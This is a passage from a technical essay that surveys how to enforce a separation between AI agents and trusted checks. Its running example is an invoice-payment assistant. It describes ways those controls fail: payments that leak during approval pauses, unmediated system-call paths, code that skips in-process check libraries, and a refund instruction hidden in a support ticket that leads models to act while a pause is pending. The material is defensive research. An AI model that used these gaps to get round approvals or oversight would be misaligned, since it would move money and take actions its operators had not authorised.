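| What must confirm the delivery | Expected wrong payments | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 10 | €42,000 |
| Both, with independent errors ($q=2\%$) | 0.2 | €840 |
| Both, with the second source wrong in half of the model's error cases ($q=50\%$) | 5 | €21,000 |

The second source can have the same overall error rate in the last two rows, so testing each source separately would not distinguish the two cases. In the final row, 5 of the second source's 20 expected errors fall on the ten invoices the model gets wrong. The correlation between the two sources' errors is only about 0.34, yet the loss is 25 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

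When two sources make the same error, it usually has a common cause. If the warehouse clerk updates the stock records from the same dispatch notice that the model misread, the records aren't an independent check on the model. A second language model that reads the same photo may make the same mistake. A barcode scan of the goods is better evidence because it depends on them physically arriving.

A second source also limits the loss if somebody learns how to mislead the model. If a fraudster can make the model report delivery every time, $p$ rises to 100%. If the second source is still wrong only 2% of the time, the company loses €84,000 on the 1,000 invoices instead of €4.2 million.

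Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying error rates as the second row of the table does. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but nobody can feasibly test for independence at that level. Some situations are hard to interpret, so different systems may fail on them together. Tests can still support modest confidence in independence or reveal a clear lack of it. In the invoice example, 1,000 undelivered test cases would be enough to distinguish 5 joint errors from the 0.2 expected if failures were independent.

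More sensors don't necessarily mean more independent evidence, because a system can combine their data badly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. As the system switched between sensors, it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it never produced a stable prediction of her path.

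*Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a design with a separate safety layer for obstacle detection. The main software uses machine learning to perceive and plan. The safety layer finds obstacles with lidar (laser ranging) and a conventional algorithm that engineers can analyse. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that this algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

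$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and settings. An obstacle of height $y$ is therefore detectable out to $(y-b)/k$, and the car must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and the safety layer's only response is a full stop.

*Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can have at most two of three properties: engineers can verify it, it doesn't intervene needlessly, and it intervenes early enough to prevent every avoidable collision. A monitor needs sophisticated perception to have the last two, and such perception is too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking, for example, gives few false alarms but may brake too late.

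The company faces a similar choice with less at stake. A rule that requires a barcode scan is easy to verify and stops payment for goods that never arrived, but it also holds up genuine invoices when staff forget to scan. If they forget 2% of the time, 200 of every 10,000 genuine invoices will wait for someone to check them. These delays may well be acceptable, because a late payment does much less harm than a car that stops without warning on a motorway.

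### Proposals that software can check completely

Sometimes the software can check everything that matters in a proposal. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, let a language model draft several steps of a plan, such as a schedule for charging a battery. A trusted program simulates the steps and rejects the plan from the first one that would break a hard limit. A second check estimates whether the safe steps are too expensive:

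$$g + \hat V(s') \le \hat V(s) + \tau\,|\hat V(s)|.$$

Here $g$ is the cost of the accepted steps, $\hat V$ is the estimated cost of finishing from a given state, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after those steps, and $\tau$ is the extra cost the operator will tolerate. The system carries out the longest run of steps that passes both checks. If none passes, a slower trusted solver chooses the next action.

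A 12-billion-parameter model broke the battery's limits in 98% of episodes when it acted directly. With the checks in place, no source of proposals broke a limit. An attacker who knew every detail of the checks could only make the system fall back on the solver at each step, which removed the time saving. On a large power-station scheduling problem, an 8-billion-parameter model made the system 2.96 times as fast as the solver alone, at 2.1% extra cost.

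The estimate $\hat V$ comes from machine learning and can be wrong. Only the cost check uses it, so an error wastes money but cannot break a hard limit. The company could apply the same division to early-payment discounts by letting the model choose which approved invoices to pay first. A poor choice would lose a discount, but every payment would still have passed the guards.

These guarantees depend on the trusted program having an accurate reading of the battery's current charge and correctly predicting how each action will change it. If the meter is wrong, the program checks the plan against the wrong charge. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly note that automated reasoning software can certify that a conclusion follows from its premises even when the premises are false. A program can fully check an invoice's arithmetic and whether it matches the order, but it can't establish from the invoice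 that a lorry reached the warehouse.

### Stopping when a fact is missing

If the guard cannot establish a fact, it can wait, as the payment does in the Deferred state described earlier. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) calls this a halt and applies it when a required fact is missing or too uncertain, depends on another unresolved fact, or contradicts the rest.

In Fernandez's example, a transfer depends on the account's status, a limit and a risk indicator, and each may have an uncertainty of at most 0.2. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1 and the rules are satisfied, the transfer goes ahead. If it is 0.35, the system halts, looks for better information and tries again. He shows that the system will eventually reach a decision if the missing facts become available and stay stable long enough for the check. He has not tested the design empirically.

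The design handles missing facts better than false ones. It needs an uncertainty value for each fact, and if that value is the model's own confidence, a false report of a delivery will pass when the model's confidence is high. Fernandez claims that tampering would show up as missing or inconsistent signals, but a consistent set of false records would produce neither. He also criticises systems that act at an "acceptable" level of risk, although his own threshold of 0.2 similarly allows action despite some risk.

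If goods never arrive, no delivery record will appear, and the payment could stay halted indefinitely. As with overdue invoices, the company needs a deadline after which a person looks into the case. Fernandez accepts that his system may halt forever and that the rules defining the required facts may be wrong.

### Decisions that nobody can check yet

For some decisions, the relevant fact doesn't exist yet. If a new supplier asks for a deposit, no record can show whether it will deliver the goods next month. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) studies such decisions, using business plans as the example. In the paper's system, RouteCast, models propose the plans and extract evidence, and fixed code calculates a ranking from what was known at the time. The system stores the ranking so that somebody can score it when the outcome is known.

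RouteCast prevents models from overwriting its calculation, but the calculation still depends on what they extract and how they classify each step of a plan. Its formula can raise or lower a step's starting probability by at most half, however much evidence a model supplies. The starting probability comes from a fixed table or another preset rule, but a misclassified step could still get the wrong starting probability.

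The pilot covered 21 past companies, six of which had succeeded. RouteCast's score had an AUC of 0.756, meaning it ranked a random success above a random failure about 76% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.471 to 0.980, so the result is compatible with guessing, which would score 0.5. A language model that judged the companies without their names scored 0.678, and one that saw the names scored 0.761, perhaps because it recognised some of them. Breaking each plan into separate steps did not measurably improve the results. Manchuliantsau presents the pilot as a feasibility test and does not claim that the forecasts are calibrated.

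A forecast can help the company decide whether to pay a deposit, but it can't serve as a guard as a delivery record can. The company can still enforce a limit on how much it loses if the forecast is wrong. It might cap deposits to new suppliers at €500 each and €2,000 in total until the first goods arrive. The payment program can check both limits from its own records, whatever the model predicts.

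## How often is the separation claimed but not enforced?

Caps on deposits protect the company only if the payment program checks them before every payment. A design document can show a check in front of every tool while the running software lets some actions bypass it. The available studies test particular frameworks, gateways and tools, but don't measure how common this problem is among deployed agents.

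Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the controls that agent frameworks provide for stopping an action. These are approval gates, which pause a run until a person decides, along with cancellation and timeouts. Khan sets out what an operator would expect of them:

- While a run waits for a decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
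- When the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the operator sees that a run has stopped, nothing more from it takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, so the software may prepare a payment during a pause but may not send it.

No framework promises all this in a formal specification. Khan infers the promise from the controls' names, the documentation and practitioners' guides. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests the whole workflow rather than one branch. Khan therefore calls each failure a contract mismatch and leaves the maintainers to say whether it is a bug or a deliberate design.

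The framework tests used no language model. Each probe was the smallest workflow that could break one of the expectations, with ordinary functions as its steps. Every effect added a line to a log, which showed when the effect happened and how many times. Khan defined what would count as a violation before running each probe. Nothing in the workflows was random, so a violation reflects how the framework works, not what a model chose.

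### Two payments and one pause

Suppose the supplier's email contains two invoices, for €4,200 and €3,000, both payable to the new account. The assistant proposes both payments at once, and the framework runs them as parallel branches of a single step. The developer has put an approval pause in the €4,200 branch and expects it to pause the whole run.

1. The framework starts both branches.
2. The €4,200 branch reaches the pause and stops.
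3. The €3,000 branch has no pause of its own, so it sends the money.
4. The step ends, the framework reports that the run is waiting, and finance receives the question.
5. Finance phones the supplier, learns that the account is false and rejects the payment. The company keeps the €4,200 but has lost the €3,000.

Khan calls this a sibling leak. A faster reviewer could not prevent it, because the €3,000 leaves before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the reviewer's decision.

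Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate, to find out exactly when the leak happens. All 577 effects on a parallel branch in the same step as the gate happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the gate on its own branch. A pause directly before a payment therefore holds that payment, but relying on it to hold anything else is dangerous.

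In the separated build, the payment program would look up the account for the €3,000 payment too and send it to finance, regardless of how the framework handled the pause.

### What the six frameworks did

The sibling leak appeared in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. They represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI asks for human input only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to bypass.

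| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
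| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | The action finishes, then CrewAI reports the timeout |

A worker thread is a separate line of execution that can keep running after the framework stops waiting for it. If the payment tool runs on one, the money may still leave after the operator sees "cancelled". In three frameworks, Khan tested Python tools written so that the framework could interrupt them, and they stopped properly in all three. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on how the tool is written, which the operator cannot see.

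The repeated actions happen because LangGraph resumes by running the interrupted step again from the start, so a payment made earlier in that step goes out twice. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid the problem by keeping completed work when they resume. The OpenAI SDK also will not set its own timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. At least some of these failures are therefore avoidable.

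Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a platform that records completed actions so that a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat a completed action, but it ran an action on one branch while a parallel branch waited for approval. Khan does not count this as a mismatch because Temporal's documentation never implies that one waiting branch pauses the others.

### How often live models trigger the leak

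The probes show that the leak can happen, but an agent triggers it only by requesting certain calls together. Khan gave four models three tasks that tend to produce the triggering pattern, in which a model requests an action that needs approval in the same turn as other calls. The action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 LangGraph runs:

| Model | Runs that leaked, out of 300 |
|---|---|
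| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

Every run that produced the pattern leaked. Khan says this is close to what the probes predict, so the uncertain part is how often models produce the pattern.

The 215 leaks also depend on how Khan wired the workflow. In the triggering pattern, the other calls only read data, which is usually harmless during a pause. But the test workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the action that needed approval on another. The results from the random workflows suggest that the action would wait if the pause were on the same branch. The live runs confirm that real models can trigger the leak in a vulnerable workflow, but they don't measure how often approvals fail in practice.

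Ordinary tasks produced the pattern much less often. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark built by other researchers. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 turns they requested an action that would need approval, and none of those turns also included a harmless read.

GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did. Requesting changes together is more dangerous because pausing one change doesn't necessarily pause the others. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying people, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Tasks with several changes are not rare, since 60 of the 165 reference solutions on τ-bench contain at least two.

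An attacker can also cause this pattern. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and ran four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other calls in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 of those runs, the refund went ahead during the pause, which was again on a different branch of the workflow.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may group their calls differently. That would change these rates but not the behaviour of the frameworks.

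### What maintainers and users have reported

Khan's evidence of the maintainers' views comes from public issue trackers. A LangGraph maintainer opened an issue about steps with two pending approvals, where answering one makes the whole step run again. In July 2026 the issue was still open as a proposed enhancement, though the project had merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs. The maintainers evidently accept that LangGraph handles parallel approvals incompletely. But the issue is about matching each answer to the right approval, so it doesn't show whether they think a pause should hold every parallel action.

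Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six were about repeated work, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. None described a sibling leak, in which one action takes effect while somebody is still deciding about another. Khan suggests that users might not notice such a leak, or might blame the tool. Even so, the public reports are better evidence for the repetition and cancellation failures than for the sibling leak.

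### A corrected count of paths

Complete mediation is hard to establish even for someone who wrote the whole system. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox and can act only through functions the kernel provides. The paper's first version claimed that there were 123 paths from agents to the system and that the gateway mediated all of them.

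Son withdrew that claim in July 2026, after building a new test program that runs inside the operating system and lists the paths. The program found 59 paths, and the gateway mediated 43 of them.

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No check needed, according to Son | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
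| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Of the ten paths that Son says need no check, five only read information, such as the list of tools, and five touch nothing that the gateway governs. Six other paths, the system calls `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`, reach governed resources without any check. Son plans to bring them under the gateway later. Excluding those ten that need no check, the gateway covers 43 of 49 paths, or 88%.

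That percentage isn't very reassuring, because a program needs only one unchecked path to avoid the checks. How much the six matter depends on where the agent runs. Son states that the sandbox gives agents no way to make system calls, so a sandboxed agent should be unable to use the six, but a program outside the sandbox could. Son therefore now claims complete mediation only for the sandbox functions and the MCP tools.

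A gateway can mediate a call and still make the wrong decision about it. This gateway's most important check uses a language model to judge whether a call is dangerous. On 101 test calls that Son labelled, the gateway allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. If the invoice assistant used this gateway, every payment might pass through it, but a model's judgement would still help decide which ones went ahead.

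### Security features that don't check authority

A system can ask for approvals, scan for attacks and keep logs without ever checking whether the caller may perform the action. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, built a benchmark around this difference. It uses eight invariants, rules that must hold whenever an agent calls a tool:

- A tool's description cannot grant any rights.
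- An approval counts only if the caller also has a matching grant.
- Trusted software, not the caller, determines which resource the call will touch.
- Grants and handles work only for the right caller.
- Each grant covers particular operations and resources, and can expire or be revoked.
- An explicit transfer of data requires a check of both its source and its destination.
- Each refusal leaves a record tied to that request.
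- Each approval belongs to one request and works once.

Liu ran 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks on five configurations. The "connection controls" in the table include an ownership check, approval prompts, logs, and scanners that warn about suspicious text.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Connection controls, operator approves every prompt | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
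| Connection controls, operator declines high-risk prompts | 3 of 18, with one unclear | 14 of 25 |
| HCP, Liu's own runtime | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| A separate gateway with the same eight rules | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The configuration that allowed 11 attacks would look well protected in a demonstration. Its approval prompts mostly moved the decision to the operator, who could either let attacks through or block much of the legitimate work. The ownership check also refused a legitimate request from someone the owner had authorised to read a note.

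The zeros are weaker evidence because Liu wrote both controllers to enforce the rules that the attacks break. They mainly confirm that the code does what Liu intended, though they also show that the rules don't depend on one architecture. Liu also configured the connection controls, so 11 of 18 is not a failure rate for commercial products.

Liu then removed 16 checks from HCP, one at a time. Six more attacks succeeded without the check for a matching grant. Removing the trusted lookup of the resource let none of the 18 attacks through, but a separate test aimed at that check produced an unauthorised read. A company could therefore lose an important check and still pass a general set of attack tests.

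In tests with real MCP servers, both controllers stopped the agent from writing to a file it had no grant for, but neither stopped it from pasting the text of a secret it had read into a call to a permitted destination. Giving the agent a handle instead of the text prevented this, unless the agent already knew the secret. No configuration protected a secret whose label was missing or wrong.

### Tools that don't match their descriptions

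A check can correctly allow a tool that does something other than what its description states. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked for such mismatches in 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. (The lead author is not the Shi who led the Progent study.) They call a tool inconsistent if

$$\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}} \quad\text{or}\quad \Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}},$$

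where $\Phi$ is what the tool does, $\Psi$ is its side effects, and the subscripts distinguish the description's claims from the code's actual behaviour. A tool therefore fails if its function differs from the description or if it has an undisclosed side effect. In one of their examples, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves the city, updates the user's profile and sends a report to an analytics service.

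Suppose the company gives the invoice assistant a tool described as "look up a supplier's bank account". If the tool's code also saves any account number it receives to the supplier register, the model can use it to register the fraudster's account, even though the company's policy lists the tool as read-only.

The team's program, DCIChecker, collects each tool's description, its code and the helper functions it uses. It then asks a language model whether the description and the code agree, and separately whether they conflict, because the wording of a question can bias the answer. If the two answers contradict each other, it uses another prompt to decide between them. DCIChecker found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, or about 1,900. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the mismatches.

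The most common problem was a description that promised more than the code could do, which is more likely to make a task fail than to cause an unauthorised effect. Some mismatches may come from outdated documentation. The one-in-ten figure is therefore not an estimate of how many tools are dangerous.

The figure is also sensitive to the detector's mistakes. If DCIChecker found every real mismatch but wrongly flagged 5% of the consistent tools, the true rate would be about 5.2%. Shi and colleagues report that asking both questions improved accuracy, but a language model still makes the final judgement.

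### Why the same gaps recur

One cause is a check that runs inside the software it is supposed to constrain. In the frameworks that Khan tested, the scheduler that runs parallel branches also carries out the pause. Khan argues that if a gate suspends only its own branch, a designer has three choices:

- make the actions on other branches wait as well, which gives up some parallel work
- let those actions go ahead, which is the leak
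- require every action to get a decision from a component that the step's schedule does not control.

That component could be part of the framework or, like SoundGate, Khan's proposed repair, a separate program.

Son gives a simpler example of the same cause. Many safety checks are libraries in the agent's own process. Code in that process can skip the library, replace its checking function with one that approves everything, or change its result afterwards. None of this requires a bug in the library, but the agent must be able to run its own code in that process, as with Faramesh's local mode.

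Another cause is a second path to the same effect that bypasses the control. The approval pause works for its own branch, but the parallel branch bypasses it. Similarly, the gateway in Anima OS works for the calls that reach it, but the six system calls do not pass through it. The month-end payment script would be another such path. Faramesh's coverage figure is ambiguous, so it is unclear whether its tests found one too.

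The remaining cause is a label that overstates what the code enforces. "Paused", "cancelled", "read-only" and "100% mediated" each describe what somebody intended or believed. People then rely on these labels, so a developer who trusts "paused" may see no reason to give the €3,000 payment its own check.

If nobody has claimed a separation, its absence is a missing feature, as with the missing delegation limits that Dantuluri and Sundi found. A company makes a false claim only when it tells others that the limits exist.

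### How far the results generalise

The probes gave the same result every time, so the failures Khan found should affect anyone who uses those framework versions in the same way. Khan chose the frameworks to cover different architectures, not to represent the market, and left out hosted agent services because nobody outside the vendor can instrument them. New releases may fix some of the failures. Khan wrote SoundGate and so has an interest in the result, but others can repeat the probes fairly easily because they need no model or paid account.

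The other samples are narrower or measure something different. Son counted paths in one experimental operating system. Liu wrote the attacks, the connection controls and both controllers. Shi and colleagues have by far the largest sample of real software, but they measured wrong descriptions, which are only one way for a separation to fail. Averaging the results into one failure rate would make no sense, because five of five frameworks, six of 49 paths, 11 of 18 attacks and 9.93% of tools are counts of different things.

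Companies themselves may not know how often they claim the separation without enforcing it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. These answers are self-reported, and the survey didn't test any controls. Still, a company that can't trace every action would have trouble noticing a payment that went out during somebody else's approval.

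## What would show that the separation is enforced?

To show that its payment check controls payments, a company has to establish four things, and the claim fails if any one of them does not hold.

| Link | What has to be true | How it could fail while the others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The written rules express what finance meant | Nobody wrote a rule about splitting one bill into two |
| Logic | The decision procedure follows the written rules | An approval for one invoice also releases another |
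| Code | The running program behaves like the procedure | A library update changes how the program compares account numbers |
| Mediation | Every payment passes through that program | The month-end script still has its own bank login |

Each link needs different evidence. A mathematical proof can show whether the procedure follows the rules, but only people in finance can confirm that these are the rules they wanted. Mediation depends on how the company has set up its machines, networks and bank logins, so a proof about the procedure would remain valid even if the month-end script paid every invoice without using the procedure.

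### SoundGate's decision rules

Khan built SoundGate to repair the framework leaks described in the previous section. It is a small Rust program that runs outside the agent framework. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, a wrapper around the tool submits the effect to SoundGate and waits for an answer. The submission contains an identifier for the run, a key for the effect and a flag for whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then works through these rules in order:

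1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released an effect with this run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

These rules don't include the company's policy. SoundGate has no access to the supplier register and no €5,000 limit, so other software has to set the approval flag correctly. If the model could set the flag, it could approve its own payments.

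An approval in SoundGate covers only the run and the key. Khan's framework tests used keys that name the effect, such as "refund" followed by an order number. With a key like that, the gate couldn't detect a change to the account number after finance approved the payment. Khan also describes keys computed from all of a call's arguments, which would be better for payments.

### What Verus, TLA+ and Loom checked

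Khan used four tools to check that SoundGate follows its rules:

| Tool | What it examined | How far the check reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the rules, one operation at a time | Any sequence of operations | All 11 items verified |
| TLC | A model of the rules in the language TLA+, with requests arriving in any order | Up to 12 combinations of run and key, about 75 million states | No violations |
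| TLAPS | The same TLA+ model | Any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof obligations proved |
| Loom | The actual Rust code | Every ordering of two competing threads, in three scenarios | No failures |

Of the four tools, only Loom ran the real program. The other three examined models, so their results apply to SoundGate only if the program behaves like the models. In one Loom scenario, two decisions about the same held effect arrive together, and Loom confirmed that exactly one releases it.

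SoundGate had two bugs that ordinary tests had missed. Randomised tests showed that if an agent resubmitted a held effect with the approval flag turned off, SoundGate released it but left the hold in place, so a later approval could release it again. Model checking then showed that a late rejection could leave an effect recorded as both released and rejected. Khan fixed both bugs, but the paper's pseudocode still doesn't check for an existing hold, so a developer who rebuilt SoundGate from it would bring back the first one.

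### Why 12 million matching operations are not a proof

To test whether the program behaves like the Verus model, Khan turned the model into a second executable program. A test harness sent the same random requests to both and compared their responses and internal records after every operation. The results matched in all 12 million operations, across 200,000 sequences.

If a test produces no failures in $n$ independent trials, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Khan applies this to the operations:

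$$\frac{3}{12{,}000{,}000} = 2.5\times10^{-7}.$$

This limit is somewhat generous because operations in the same sequence affect one another. Counting sequences instead of operations gives a limit of 3 in 200,000, or about one disagreement per 67,000 sequences of 60 operations. Both limits apply only to requests like those the harness generates, so the two programs could still disagree in situations it never generates.

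Khan therefore calls the result "refinement evidence". A program refines a model if the model allows everything the program can do, and a refinement proof would cover every possible sequence. Khan also compared the two exhaustively for two runs with two keys each, covering 729 states and 14,580 possible steps, and again found no disagreement. An attempt to check the deployed Rust code with another tool, Kani, got stuck in the standard library's data structures.

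Khan also planted five faults in the decision code to check that the tests could fail. The exhaustive comparison caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which appears only when a decision and a cancellation arrive at the same moment.

Neither approach can find a mistake that the model and the program share. In both, an approval covers a run and a key but not the account number, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

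SoundGate's trusted base includes the Rust compiler and standard library, the operating system, the network software, the storage device and the code that verifies signatures on approvals. Khan sent the running gate 180,000 malformed messages, and none caused a release. This is good evidence that the gate refuses malformed input, but it doesn't verify the components in the trusted base.

### What the seL4 proof covers

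In 2009, Klein and colleagues completed a full refinement proof for seL4, the capability-based kernel mentioned earlier. They proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows, whatever programs run on top. The proof took about 20 person-years. Later work extended the result to the compiled machine code on some processors, and also proved that one component can change another's data only if the capabilities handed out at the start permit it.

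These proofs still assume that the hardware works as modelled and that the boot code is correct. Devices that write directly to memory need separate control, and the confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. The proofs also apply only to particular processors and configurations.

The company could run the agent in one seL4 component and the payment program in another, and give only the payment program a capability to the network card. The kernel's proof would then support the mediation claim on that machine. It would not show that the payment program applies the right rules, and it would not cover a script running on another computer.

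### Making the gate the only way out

SoundGate's guarantees apply only to effects that a tool submits to it. If a developer forgets to wrap a payment call, the payment goes out without passing through the gate. Scanning the code for unwrapped calls can catch some of these mistakes, but Khan notes that it misses calls chosen at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

Khan implemented the stronger remedy in two ways, both using the Linux kernel. One puts the tool in a private network that contains only the gate, so the tool has no route to any other address. The other attaches small programs to the kernel's network functions, and these programs refuse every destination except the gate. With either in place, a tool that someone forgot to wrap fails on first use instead of making an unchecked payment. Khan reran the repair tests for five frameworks inside the private network. All passed,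 and the kernel refused an unwrapped tool's attempt to connect elsewhere.

In the invoice system, a tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the bank, even after the gate has released the payment. This problem didn't arise in Khan's confined tests because they needed no outside service. The company would need a separate executor that holds the bank credentials and sends a payment only after the gate releases it. That executor would be part of the trusted base.

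Network rules also miss effects that don't start with a network connection. Some companies, for example, pay by writing a file to a shared folder, where banking software collects it. Khan tested further kernel restrictions for such cases. An unconfined tool got past the gate through a file, a local socket and shared memory, but all three attempts failed with the restrictions on.

### What SoundGate costs and leaves out

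Khan tested whether the gate delays or blocks approved changes, using a customer-service benchmark in which a program approved every change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3. Episodes took about 37 seconds each with or without the gate. The delay was small, but 20 changes are too few to reveal rare wrongful refusals.

A payment system should also save each release to disk before acting on it. With saving turned on, the median delay was roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible compared with the time it takes to phone a supplier.

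Khan lists several things that SoundGate is not meant to do. It doesn't detect prompt injection, judge whether a person's decision is wise or prompt, or distribute the secret keys used to sign decisions. It can't make a multi-stage payment succeed or fail as a whole, so if finance approves a card authorisation and later rejects the charge, the authorisation stands until someone cancels it. SoundGate also doesn't ensure that a held payment ever gets a decision, although Khan tested an optional timer that rejects payments after a deadline.

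### Running the functions that were proved

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues reduced the gap between logic and code in Agenra by writing its core in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The deployed monitor runs the same functions that the proofs describe, so nobody has to check that the core matches a separate model.

The software around the core is in Python, and nobody has proved it correct. It translates the company's policy into Lean's terms, passes requests back and forth and calls the tools. If it turned a limit of €5,000 into €50,000, the core would enforce the wrong limit. It must also call each tool with exactly the arguments that Lean checked. The trusted base also includes the Lean compiler, the scanners that classify data and the people who approve actions. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues state that none of their results verifies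 the complete integration.

Agenra's approvals are narrower than SoundGate's. A permit covers one operation with its exact arguments, including the identity of each stored value. If the agent recomputes a report, it needs a new approval even if the text is identical. As with Agenra's quotas, a failed attempt uses up the permit.

Their example of a missing rule shows why the policy needs its own evidence. The core correctly enforced each version of the policy, including those that were missing rules. The task was to send Alice the public part of a private report. The original policy required the text to be public but didn't restrict its source. When the team replayed calls recorded from live agents, the monitor accepted five that used text from another source, though a handwritten guard rejected all five. A new rule about the text's origin blocked those five and still allowed the six legitimate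 ways to deliver the report. An agent could still pass an attacker's text through the tool that prepares the public version, and blocking that takes another rule.

Agenra also searches for sequences of actions that would break a stated requirement, while checking whether a useful outcome is possible. In the report task, the search found no forbidden message within five events, but it also found no way to deliver the report. Agenra marks such a result as vacuous. The search found a way to deliver the report in six events, and no violation within eight. When the team allowed two messages instead of one, the search found a way to send the report twice.

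The time needed for exhaustive search grows quickly with the number of events, from 0.8 seconds for six events to 154 seconds for eight. It is still practical for small jobs. A model of a supplier payment had only 54 states to explore within four events, and the search found a violation after the team widened the payment permissions.

### A proof with every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to supply a proof with each tool call. Instead of listing permitted calls, the company writes a constraint $C$ that must hold at all times. It also provides a model $D$ of everything each tool might do. A trusted program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. For a call with input $i$, when the agent sees only a view $v$ of the current state, the main part of that statement is

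$$\forall s:\ \big(\mathrm{View}(s)=v \,\wedge\, C(s)\big) \Rightarrow \forall s':\ \big(D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big).$$

Here $s$ is any possible current state and $s'$ is any state the call might lead to. The agent has to show that the constraint still holds after every modelled outcome, from every current state consistent with what it can see. The model must also allow at least one outcome, because otherwise an unmodelled call would pass automatically.

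The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is valid. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is much easier. For the invoice, the constraint might be that money goes only to accounts that are registered or that finance has approved. While the new account is neither, the statement is false and a sound checker will accept no proof of it. Once the approval is in the records, the agent can give a short proof.

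The company's rules are simple enough for an ordinary guard to check directly, so a proof for each payment would add little. Proofs are more useful when the safe actions are hard to list in advance but a particular action can be justified.

The guarantee holds for any agent, including a malicious one, but it depends on seven assumptions about everything else. Four of them are that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as specified, the models cover everything the tools can do, and the agent has no other way to act. Two more connect the records to the world. Fidelity means that the records stay accurate, which fails if a model misreads a delivery note. Adequacy means that keeping the constraint is enough to give the protection the company wants, which fails if a payment is within budget in the company's records but the bank charges an extra fee that the records leave out.

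Ciliberto and colleagues checked their definitions and theorems in Lean. They have not evaluated whether agents can find the proofs in time or at a reasonable cost.

| Link | SoundGate | Agenra | Proof-Carrying Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Set outside the gate | Written by the application's developer | Agreed by the parties |
| Logic | Proved for a model | Proved for the core's functions | Proved, with a further proof for each call |
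| Code | Tested against the model | The core runs the proved functions, and the Python layer is trusted | Assumed to follow the specified algorithm |
| Mediation | Enforced by kernel rules where the company installs them | Assumed | Assumed, with a sandbox as the suggested means |

### When the bank takes over

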